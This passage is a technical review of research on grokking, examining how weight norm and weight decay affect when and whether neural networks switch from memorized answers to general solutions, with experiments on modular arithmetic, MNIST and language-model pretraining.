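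### Penalties on something other than the weight norm

Notsawo and colleagues proved that the delay is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength) for a broad class of penalties, if the penalty favors the solution that generalizes. The proof also requires the penalty to be weak and the loss to satisfy a condition near the starting weights. The 1/λ pattern in the grokking sweeps is therefore not specific to weight norm.

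Their simplest example is sparse recovery, which means finding a list of mostly zero numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Suppose the only measurement of two unknowns is a₁ + 2a₂ = 2. The sparse answer is (0, 1), but the answer with the smallest ordinary norm is (0.4, 0.8), whose norm is 0.89 compared with 1 for the sparse answer. The sparse answer has the smaller sum of absolute values, 1 compared with 1.2. A penalty on that sum therefore moves the solution from (0.4, 0.8) to (0, 1), so the ordinary norm rises as the solution generalizes.

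The full experiment had 100 unknowns, 5 of them nonzero, and 30 measurements. With a very weak penalty on absolute values (10⁻⁵), the model fitted the measurements early and recovered the unknowns only much later. Notsawo's group saw the same pattern when they used a nuclear-norm penalty to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its entries.

An L2 penalty can't solve the sparse problem no matter how long training lasts, because it leads to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. With large initial weights, the penalty produced a sudden drop in test error as the norm fell, but the model still didn't find the right solution. The group calls this "grokking without understanding". A falling norm is therefore neither necessary for generalization nor sufficient for it.

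Depth can also replace a penalty. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each unknown as a product of two or more trainable numbers, all starting close to zero, the model recovered the sparse answer without any regularization. With two equal factors, an unknown changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the ones that start to grow outgrow the rest, which stay near zero. The reliable feature in Gning and Dohmatob's model grows in the same way.

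Norm pressure could still explain this result, although the result looks like more evidence against it. If a is a product uv, the smallest possible value of u² + v² is 2|a|. In the two-unknown example, the sparse answer needs a total squared weight of 2, while (0.4, 0.8) needs 2.4. The sparse answer therefore has the smaller weight norm once the unknowns are products. The depth experiment shows that explicit decay is unnecessary, but it doesn't rule out an implicit bias toward small weights. The result with absolute-value penalties is harder to reconcile with norm pressure, because there training moves away from a solution with a smaller norm.

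### What a rising norm can and can't refute

*When Data Falls Short* makes the strongest claim about rising norms, but its experiments test something narrower, because the networks whose norm rises throughout were trained with distillation. The paper first trained a teacher network on arithmetic modulo 113 until it grokked, then trained a student on arithmetic modulo 107, partly on the correct answers and partly on the teacher's output probabilities. Students trained this way could generalize without weight decay from as little as 20% of the pairs.

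Networks trained without a teacher did depend on weight decay. On 30% of the pairs, they grokked with AdamW at λ = 1 but not with Adam at λ = 0 within 15,000 steps, even though the training already used StableMax. So preventing softmax collapse isn't always enough for grokking, at least in runs of that length. The students show that a network can reach a general solution while its weight norm rises, but they are a poor test of what drives a network away from memorized answers, because the teacher had already found the general method and could pass on information about it.

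All of this is compatible with norm pressure. The logits may have grown along with the norm, as in the earlier two-layer example, so under cross-entropy the norm can rise while the norm per unit of margin falls.

A rising norm is even less informative under StableMax, because the norm should rise whichever solution the network is using. To give the correct answer a probability of 99.9% against 112 equally unlikely wrong answers under an ordinary softmax, the correct logit must exceed the others by about 11.6. Under StableMax, the gap must be about 670 if the correct logit and the others are equally far from zero. A three-layer homogeneous network using the same solution would need almost four times the norm to produce that larger gap.

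Prieto and colleagues, *When Data Falls Short*, and Prakash and Martin all report the raw norm without dividing it by the margin. Notsawo's group also plots raw norms for modular addition. Lyu and Li tracked the normalized margin without weight decay, but in an ordinary image classifier, and Varma and colleagues compared norms at matched logits in networks trained with decay. None of these studies measured norm per unit of margin in a network that groks at λ = 0. The measurement needs only the saved weights and the smallest margin on the training data.

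The reply doesn't work when the targets fix the outputs, as in sparse recovery and Gning and Dohmatob's model. In both, the generalizing solution needs more norm to produce the same training outputs. These cases disprove the claim that generalizing always requires less norm, but they leave open whether it does for modular addition under cross-entropy.

### When the general solution is itself transient

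Prakash and Martin continued training their MNIST network for ten times as long as it took to reach peak test accuracy. By 10⁷ steps, test accuracy had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the weight norm kept rising. They call this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking that Varma's group predicted because they kept the training set the same and used no weight decay.

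With λ = 0.01, test accuracy fell slightly after its peak and then held steady for a long time. At a learning rate of 0.0005, this decay would halve a weight in about 139,000 steps if gradients didn't counteract it, so the run was long enough for the decay to have a large effect. Weight decay helped preserve the solution the network already had, much as the L2 penalty preserved in-context learning in the picture task.

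An extended version of the study, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, includes a run with smaller initial weights and gives averages for each phase:

| Phase | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| Before generalizing | 49% | 17.5 |
| Generalizing | 89% | 16.8 |
| Collapse | 62% | 27.6 |

Squared error fixes the training targets here, so larger logits can't explain the higher weight norm during the collapse. Weight decay would oppose this increase, which may be why it protects the general solution. But the lack of weight decay doesn't explain why training leaves a solution that already fits the data. One clue is that a few weights become extremely large. Some first-layer weights in the collapsed network also resemble individual digits, which suggests that the network has gone back to memorizing.

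The evidence from other tasks is less clear. A transformer trained on modular addition fell from 97% to 68% test accuracy, well above chance, although the paper's abstract describes a collapse "back to chance". The paper doesn't state the decay strength for this network, so the collapse can't count as a result at λ = 0. In one such network, the strongest wave of the general circuit was about seven times as large in the average logits after the collapse as before. The circuit was still there, so something else in the logits must have grown enough to override it.

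In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) report a similar decline in a GPT-2-style language model that had learned to combine two facts into a third. They also note that weight decay of 0.01 weakens the collapse in the MNIST network without eliminating it.

Both short and long runs without decay can mislead. An experimenter who tested the MNIST network only at 10⁷ steps would not know that it had generalized well earlier.

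## Setting the weight norm directly or changing decay during a run

Networks still grok when researchers hold their weight norm fixed, but they take longer at higher norms. The norm therefore has a large effect on when a network drops its memorized answers, but there is much less evidence that it determines whether the network drops them. Changing weight decay partway through a run also mostly shifts the timing of grokking.

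### A band of good norms

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks at many fixed weight norms by rescaling the weights after every step. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero at larger ones. Test loss was lowest in a range of intermediate norms, which they call the Goldilocks zone.

They used this to explain the delay in grokking. A network that starts above the band quickly fits its training data without moving far, but generalizes only after decay brings its norm down to the band. If decay alone shrinks the norm, the delay is inversely proportional to λ and grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the starting norm to the band's norm, as in the later formulas from Lyu's and Truong's groups.

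The group tested this on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. With initial weights half the standard size, it generalized quickly at every decay strength λ, including zero. With initial weights twice the standard size, it failed to generalize without decay, generalized slowly with weak decay and generalized faster with strong decay. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ.

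Larger initial weights also produced delayed generalization on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules. In the molecule experiment, test loss fell sharply only after about 10,000 steps, although weight decay was zero. Liu and colleagues infer that some implicit regularization must have been present. On arithmetic tasks, they nearly eliminated grokking by holding the weight norm at a small value.

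However, the band depends on how long each network trains. The group treated the weights at the end of each fixed-norm run as the best available at that norm, but a high test loss at a large norm could instead mean that the network had not yet reached the general solution.

### Holding the norm fixed for longer

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues gave such networks more time. They trained a small perceptron on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 59, using AdamW with λ = 1. Without intervention, the network grokked at a norm of about 54.6.

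They then repeated the runs with the same initial weights and training pairs. From a fixed step after memorization, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every update to keep the total norm at ρ times 54.6. They didn't reset Adam's running averages, and the norm could still shift between layers. The table gives the median number of steps to grok at four learning rates η, with 16 seeds per entry.

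| Norm held at | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 (ρ = 0.85) | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 (ρ = 1.00) | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 (ρ = 1.15) | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 (ρ = 1.30) | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

Every network at the three lower norms grokked. At the highest norm, at least 12 of 16 grokked before training stopped at 30,000 steps, but none did so before step 20,000 at the standard learning rate of 0.001. The group had previously stopped such runs at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

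A finer sweep, with ten norms, gave the delay law

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{\alpha\rho}, \qquad \alpha \approx 7.64$$

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. The 95% confidence interval for α is 7.47 to 7.81. Each increase in the norm by 10% of its usual grokking value therefore makes grokking take about 2.1 times as long. At ρ = 1.30, the delay was only about 0.7 times what the formula predicts, so the growth slows at high norms. For four moduli from 41 to 71, α was between 7.1 and 7.9.

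Modulo 31 was an exception. When the group held the norm 15% below its usual grokking value, the network memorized the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose too slowly to count as grokking within the run. Evidently, a norm can also be too small for the general solution to form easily.

### Why the clamp is almost a removal test

AdamW's decay multiplies all the weight matrices by the same factor, and the clamp then undoes that multiplication. Let u be Adam's gradient update. Before rescaling, the new weights are

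$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta u = (1-\eta\lambda)\left(w - \frac{\eta}{1-\eta\lambda}\,u\right)$$

The clamp fixes the total norm, so only the direction of the expression in the last bracket matters. With ηλ = 0.001, decay only makes the gradient step 0.1% larger. Decay helped shape the network before the clamp began, but afterward minimizing the loss removed the memorized answers with almost no contribution from decay. This agrees with Prieto's results, in which networks trained with an optimizer that limited norm growth generalized without decay.

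In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong and colleagues proved that in ordinary training with decay, a delayed switch requires the norm to be higher at memorization than after grokking. The theorem doesn't extend to training at a fixed norm, since the clamped networks still switch even though their norm can't fall.

Norm pressure can still explain which solution the network ends up with. Clamping the norm shows that grokking doesn't require the norm to fall, but the general solution may need less norm to produce logits of a given size, and so reach a lower loss at any fixed norm.

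The delay law also suggests how a network could stay stuck forever at λ = 0, even if the norm affects only the speed of the switch. Without decay the norm usually keeps growing, so progress keeps slowing. Suppose progress per step is proportional to $e^{-\alpha\rho}$ and the norm grows with the logarithm of training time. If ρ rises by more than about 0.3 per tenfold increase in training time, total progress is bounded, and the bound may be too low for the network ever to grok. This is an extrapolation, and the slower growth in the delay at ρ = 1.30 suggests that the norm would have to rise faster than that.

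### Other explanations for the delay

A larger norm also lowers the effective learning rate, which is η/‖w‖ for Adam in networks with normalization layers. This reduction can't explain much of the delay here. Going from the lowest to the highest norm in the table reduces η/‖w‖ by a factor of 1.5, yet the delay grows about 19-fold at η = 0.001. Changing η by a factor of eight changes the delay only 1.7- to 3.2-fold.

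The repeated rescaling isn't responsible either. The group used the same procedure to clamp networks at their usual grokking norm, and those networks grokked at about the usual time.

It is harder to tell whether the clamp has any effect that changing the decay strength wouldn't. Low-norm clamps sped up grokking about as much as stronger decay did, so Truong's group doesn't count that as a separate effect. They argue that the delays from high-norm clamps are separate, because no decay setting produces such norms. But their comparison used only λ from 1 to 8. Elsewhere in the paper, unclamped networks at λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63, the same norm as the clamp at ρ = 1.15. If those networks take about 13,000 steps to grok, as the clamped ones do, the clamp may only be reproducing the effect of weak decay.

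Briefly changing the weight norm has very little effect on grokking time. When the group rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual grokking norm, grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. Weight decay stayed on at λ = 1, so the norm soon returned to its usual course. Starting from small weights had little effect for the same reason.

Logit size explains most of the delay, as Truong's separate experiment with rescaled logits showed. The norm matters in this network mainly because larger weights give larger logits, which make the answers more confident and leave less training loss to drive the network toward a better solution.

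The effect also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalization, clamping any one group of weights changed the delay by no more than about a factor of two. Without layer normalization, the delay law held again with α of about 15, so a 10% higher norm made grokking take 4.7 times as long. At 15% above the usual norm, the median network needed about 74,000 steps to grok, so a run stopped at 30,000 steps would have looked like permanent memorization.

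On sparse parity, the clamp had no effect beyond that of decay. Networks clamped at a high norm were slow to grok, but so were networks with weak decay that reached the same norm without the clamp. The group suggests that this task has general solutions at many norms, but hasn't tested this.

### Norms measured when grokking happens

Several studies have measured the norm during ordinary training without setting it. Manir and Rupa found that five networks of width 512 grokked at an average norm of 0.0219 ± 0.0032, despite differing in architecture, activation function and decay strength. Manir and Rupa interpret this norm as a threshold below which the general solution becomes accessible. A sixth network, of width 256, grokked at 0.0695.

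These values are root-mean-square norms, which measure the typical size of a single weight. The transformers have nearly three times as many weights as the perceptrons, so similar values don't mean similar total norms. Multiplying by the square root of the number of weights gives total norms of roughly 23 to 25 for the three perceptrons and about 29 and 46 for the two transformers. Each measurement comes from a single seed.

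A 15% spread around the average is also large enough to matter. In Truong's clamped perceptron, a norm 15% above the usual value more than tripled the time to grok.

Manir and Rupa compared a network using GELU activations with one using ReLU. The two grokked at nearly the same norm, 0.0225 for GELU and 0.0219 for ReLU, but the ReLU network took 6.9 times as long. They conclude that the activation function affects how fast the norm reaches the threshold but not the threshold itself. However, the GELU network in this comparison had twice the decay strength. At equal decay, the GELU network grokked at a norm of 0.0236 and the ReLU network took 3.3 times as long, so the pattern remains but the gap in time is about half as large.

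If several networks grok at the same weight norm, that doesn't show that reaching the norm causes grokking. With weight decay on, the norm usually settles toward a level where the shrinkage from decay balances the gradient updates, so anything that happens late in training happens near that level. Suppose the norm falls from 100 toward 50 and the remaining distance halves every 1,000 steps. The norm will be 51.6 at step 5,000 and 50.05 at step 10,000. Two networks that grok at those times will appear to share a precise threshold, even if the norm has no influence on grokking in either.

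Truong's results fit this explanation. In unclamped runs, the norm at grokking varied by only 1 to 2% when the group changed the share of pairs used for training, and by less than 1% across a tenfold range of learning rates at λ = 3. But it rose from about 49 to 63 when the group lowered weight decay from λ = 3 to λ = 0.3, as it would if decay set the norm. When the group clamped the norm at other values, the networks grokked at those values too.

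Networks with similar weight norms can also behave quite differently. In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained perceptrons with 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits, starting from weights eight times the standard size. At each depth, the norms of networks trained on different numbers of digits fell smoothly along largely overlapping curves, but the networks generalized differently. The deep networks showed ordinary grokking with 5,000 digits, while with 7,000 their test accuracy rose in two separate stages.

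A layer's feature rank, the number of independent directions in its outputs, tracked these changes better than the norm did, though this is also only a correlation. The result shows that the norm can't predict generalization when the amount of data changes. It doesn't conflict with the clamp experiment, which compares networks trained on the same data.

The order of events doesn't settle the question either. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, observed that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, on both handwritten digits and addition modulo 113. They call a falling norm sufficient for grokking but not necessary. They prove that test accuracy is at least the share of test inputs that lie within a certain distance of a training input. This distance grows as the norm shrinks, unless the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it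 curves around the solution) increases enough to cancel the effect.

The theorem is of little use for modular addition. It covers only held-out pairs within a certain distance of a training pair, and that distance can't exceed 1. If each number is encoded as a list of zeros with a single 1, two different pairs are always at least √2 apart, so the theorem guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero. For this task, the only evidence that a falling norm is sufficient is the observed order of events.

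### Changing decay before the switch

In the ordinary removal test, removing decay also affects how the network memorizes. Changing λ after memorization avoids this problem. Lin and Wang (2026) did this in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They saved networks at many points between memorization and grokking, raised or lowered decay for 500 epochs, then restored it and continued training. They ran 239,260 such branches from 70 original runs on three tasks.

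In their main task, the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. A temporary change in weight decay soon after memorization could make grokking earlier or later, with no consistent pattern. When the change came later, but while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases in decay brought grokking forward more and larger decreases delayed it more.

Lin and Wang also checked whether the changed runs reached a different general solution. They took the weights of the original and changed networks when each first reached 95% test accuracy, then measured the test loss along a straight line between them. The loss often rose along this line when decay was changed early, which suggests separate solutions, but hardly rose when decay was changed late. Late changes in decay therefore seem to alter when the network reaches a general solution, with little effect on which one it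 reaches.

In the original runs on this task, the total norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorization during the long wait before generalization. Decay kept shrinking the weights, but gradient updates rebuilt them at about the same rate. A network can apparently move toward a general solution while its norm hardly changes, which a threshold explanation doesn't predict. The temporary changes in decay may still have worked by changing the norm, since the 4% figure describes only runs where decay was left unchanged.

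These runs are not typical, because the study used only runs in which accuracy rose suddenly after a long wait. Of 1,000 initial runs on the main task, 105 qualified, and Lin and Wang analyzed the first 30.

*ILDR* (2026), which proposes an early warning measure for grokking, changed the weight decay λ during training and kept the new value. The three original runs, with λ = 1, grokked after 5,567 steps on average. Raising λ to 3 shortly before the expected switch made grokking happen 300 to 800 steps earlier. Cutting it to 0.1 delayed grokking to an average of 16,267 steps, about 2.9 times the original average.

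The effect looks much larger if we count only the steps after the change. The interventions that sped up grokking began at about step 4,700 on average, when the original runs had about 900 steps left. If the cut to 0.1 came at the same time, it lengthened the remaining wait from about 900 steps to about 11,600, or roughly 13 times as long. That is close to the tenfold increase expected if the delay is proportional to 1/λ, so decay still mattered late in the wait.

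Cutting the learning rate tenfold gives the same ηλ as cutting λ tenfold, but it had a more severe effect. Two of the three networks never grokked during the run. A lower learning rate also makes the general circuit form more slowly, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the timescale of decay.

The exact timing of a brief change can also matter. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) raised decay in a single spike when a measure of the attention pattern peaked. The spike could trigger grokking, but only if it came very close to the peak, and a smoothly varying decay strength worked earlier.

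None of these three interventions removes decay permanently after memorization. Removing it at several different points would show when the network needs decay, which Nanda's run at λ = 0 left open. If the network still groks when decay stops at the start of cleanup, decay was needed at most to build the general circuit. If its test accuracy stays low, decay is also needed to clear away the memorized answers. The experimenter would have to rule out rounding errors in both cases.

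A similar test could help explain the results for in-context learning (ICL). The penalty experiments by Singh and colleagues compare whole runs, so the penalty could have preserved ICL by slowing the growth of its competitor from the start. Turning the penalty on only after ICL has peaked would show whether it can also preserve ICL once the competitor has formed. Turning it off late in a run where ICL has survived would show whether ICL still depends on the penalty.

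### Removing decay after grokking

Keeping a general solution seems to require less decay than reaching it. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained a small transformer on 50 sequences of brackets to predict how deeply nested each position is. It grokked within 1,400 steps with λ = 1, but no run grokked with λ = 0. Xu then resumed training from an already grokked network at each of four decay strengths.

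| λ after grokking | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 14.3 |

Without decay, the norm grew to 2.6 times its value in the unchanged run, but accuracy was less than one percentage point lower, so the general solution didn't need a small norm to persist. Removing decay did change the network internally. A simple linear model could then predict the nesting depth from the network's activations much more accurately. Xu concludes that the learned method persists and that decay mainly changes how the network represents it.

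The general solution might still disappear in a longer run. The MNIST network in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* kept its general solution for a long time before losing it. That network was trained with λ = 0 from the start, so it isn't a direct comparison.

### Temporary decay in language models

Turning decay off doesn't immediately undo its effects. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) trained language models with Muon, an optimizer that keeps the size of each weight matrix's update roughly constant. In five pairs of runs with 162-million-parameter models, they set λ to 0.3 for the first 10% of steps and to zero afterward. The final loss averaged 3.170, compared with 3.187 for models that never had decay and 3.178 for the best constant decay they tried.

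Early weight decay can lower the loss long after the decay ends. A model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained with weight decay of λ = 0.15 for the first 44% of training. When decay ended, its loss was 0.26 higher than that of a model trained without decay. It caught up only after 73% of training, then finished 0.0275 lower. Its weight norms were 12 to 16% of the other model's when decay ended and 60 to 66% at the end of training.

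To test whether the smaller norms caused the later improvement, Arefin's group took two 162-million-parameter models, one trained with early weight decay and one without any, and swapped their weight norms at the point where decay stopped. Each model kept the direction of its own weights. The model without decay gained 96% of the benefit of early decay, and the model with early decay lost 97% of it. At 405 million parameters, the figures were 91% and 71%.

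A single rescaling had almost no effect in Truong's grokking experiment, where training continued with λ = 1, which pulled the norm back to its usual course. The language models probably responded differently because they continued training without decay, so their norms could stay different for the rest of training.

Smaller weights helped these models by making each update larger relative to the weights, which raised the effective learning rate. When Arefin and colleagues fixed the norms and copied only the relative update sizes from the two kinds of run, they reproduced the order of the results and a similar difference in loss. This effect doesn't show whether one solution needs less norm than another.

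The benefit depends on timing and the optimizer. The same 10% period of decay made the final loss worse when it began 60% of the way through training. With AdamW, early decay helped at 162 million parameters but hurt at 405 million.

The study measures loss and doesn't identify a transient solution or a successor, so it can't show that temporary decay causes a switch between them. It does complicate any test that turns decay off midway, because the network keeps the smaller weights that decay produced, and its effective learning rate can remain higher than in a run that never had decay. If the successor then takes over at λ = 0, the earlier decay may still be responsible. Repeating the run with the weights rescaled when decay is removed, as Arefin's group did, would show how much of the result depends on the smaller norm.
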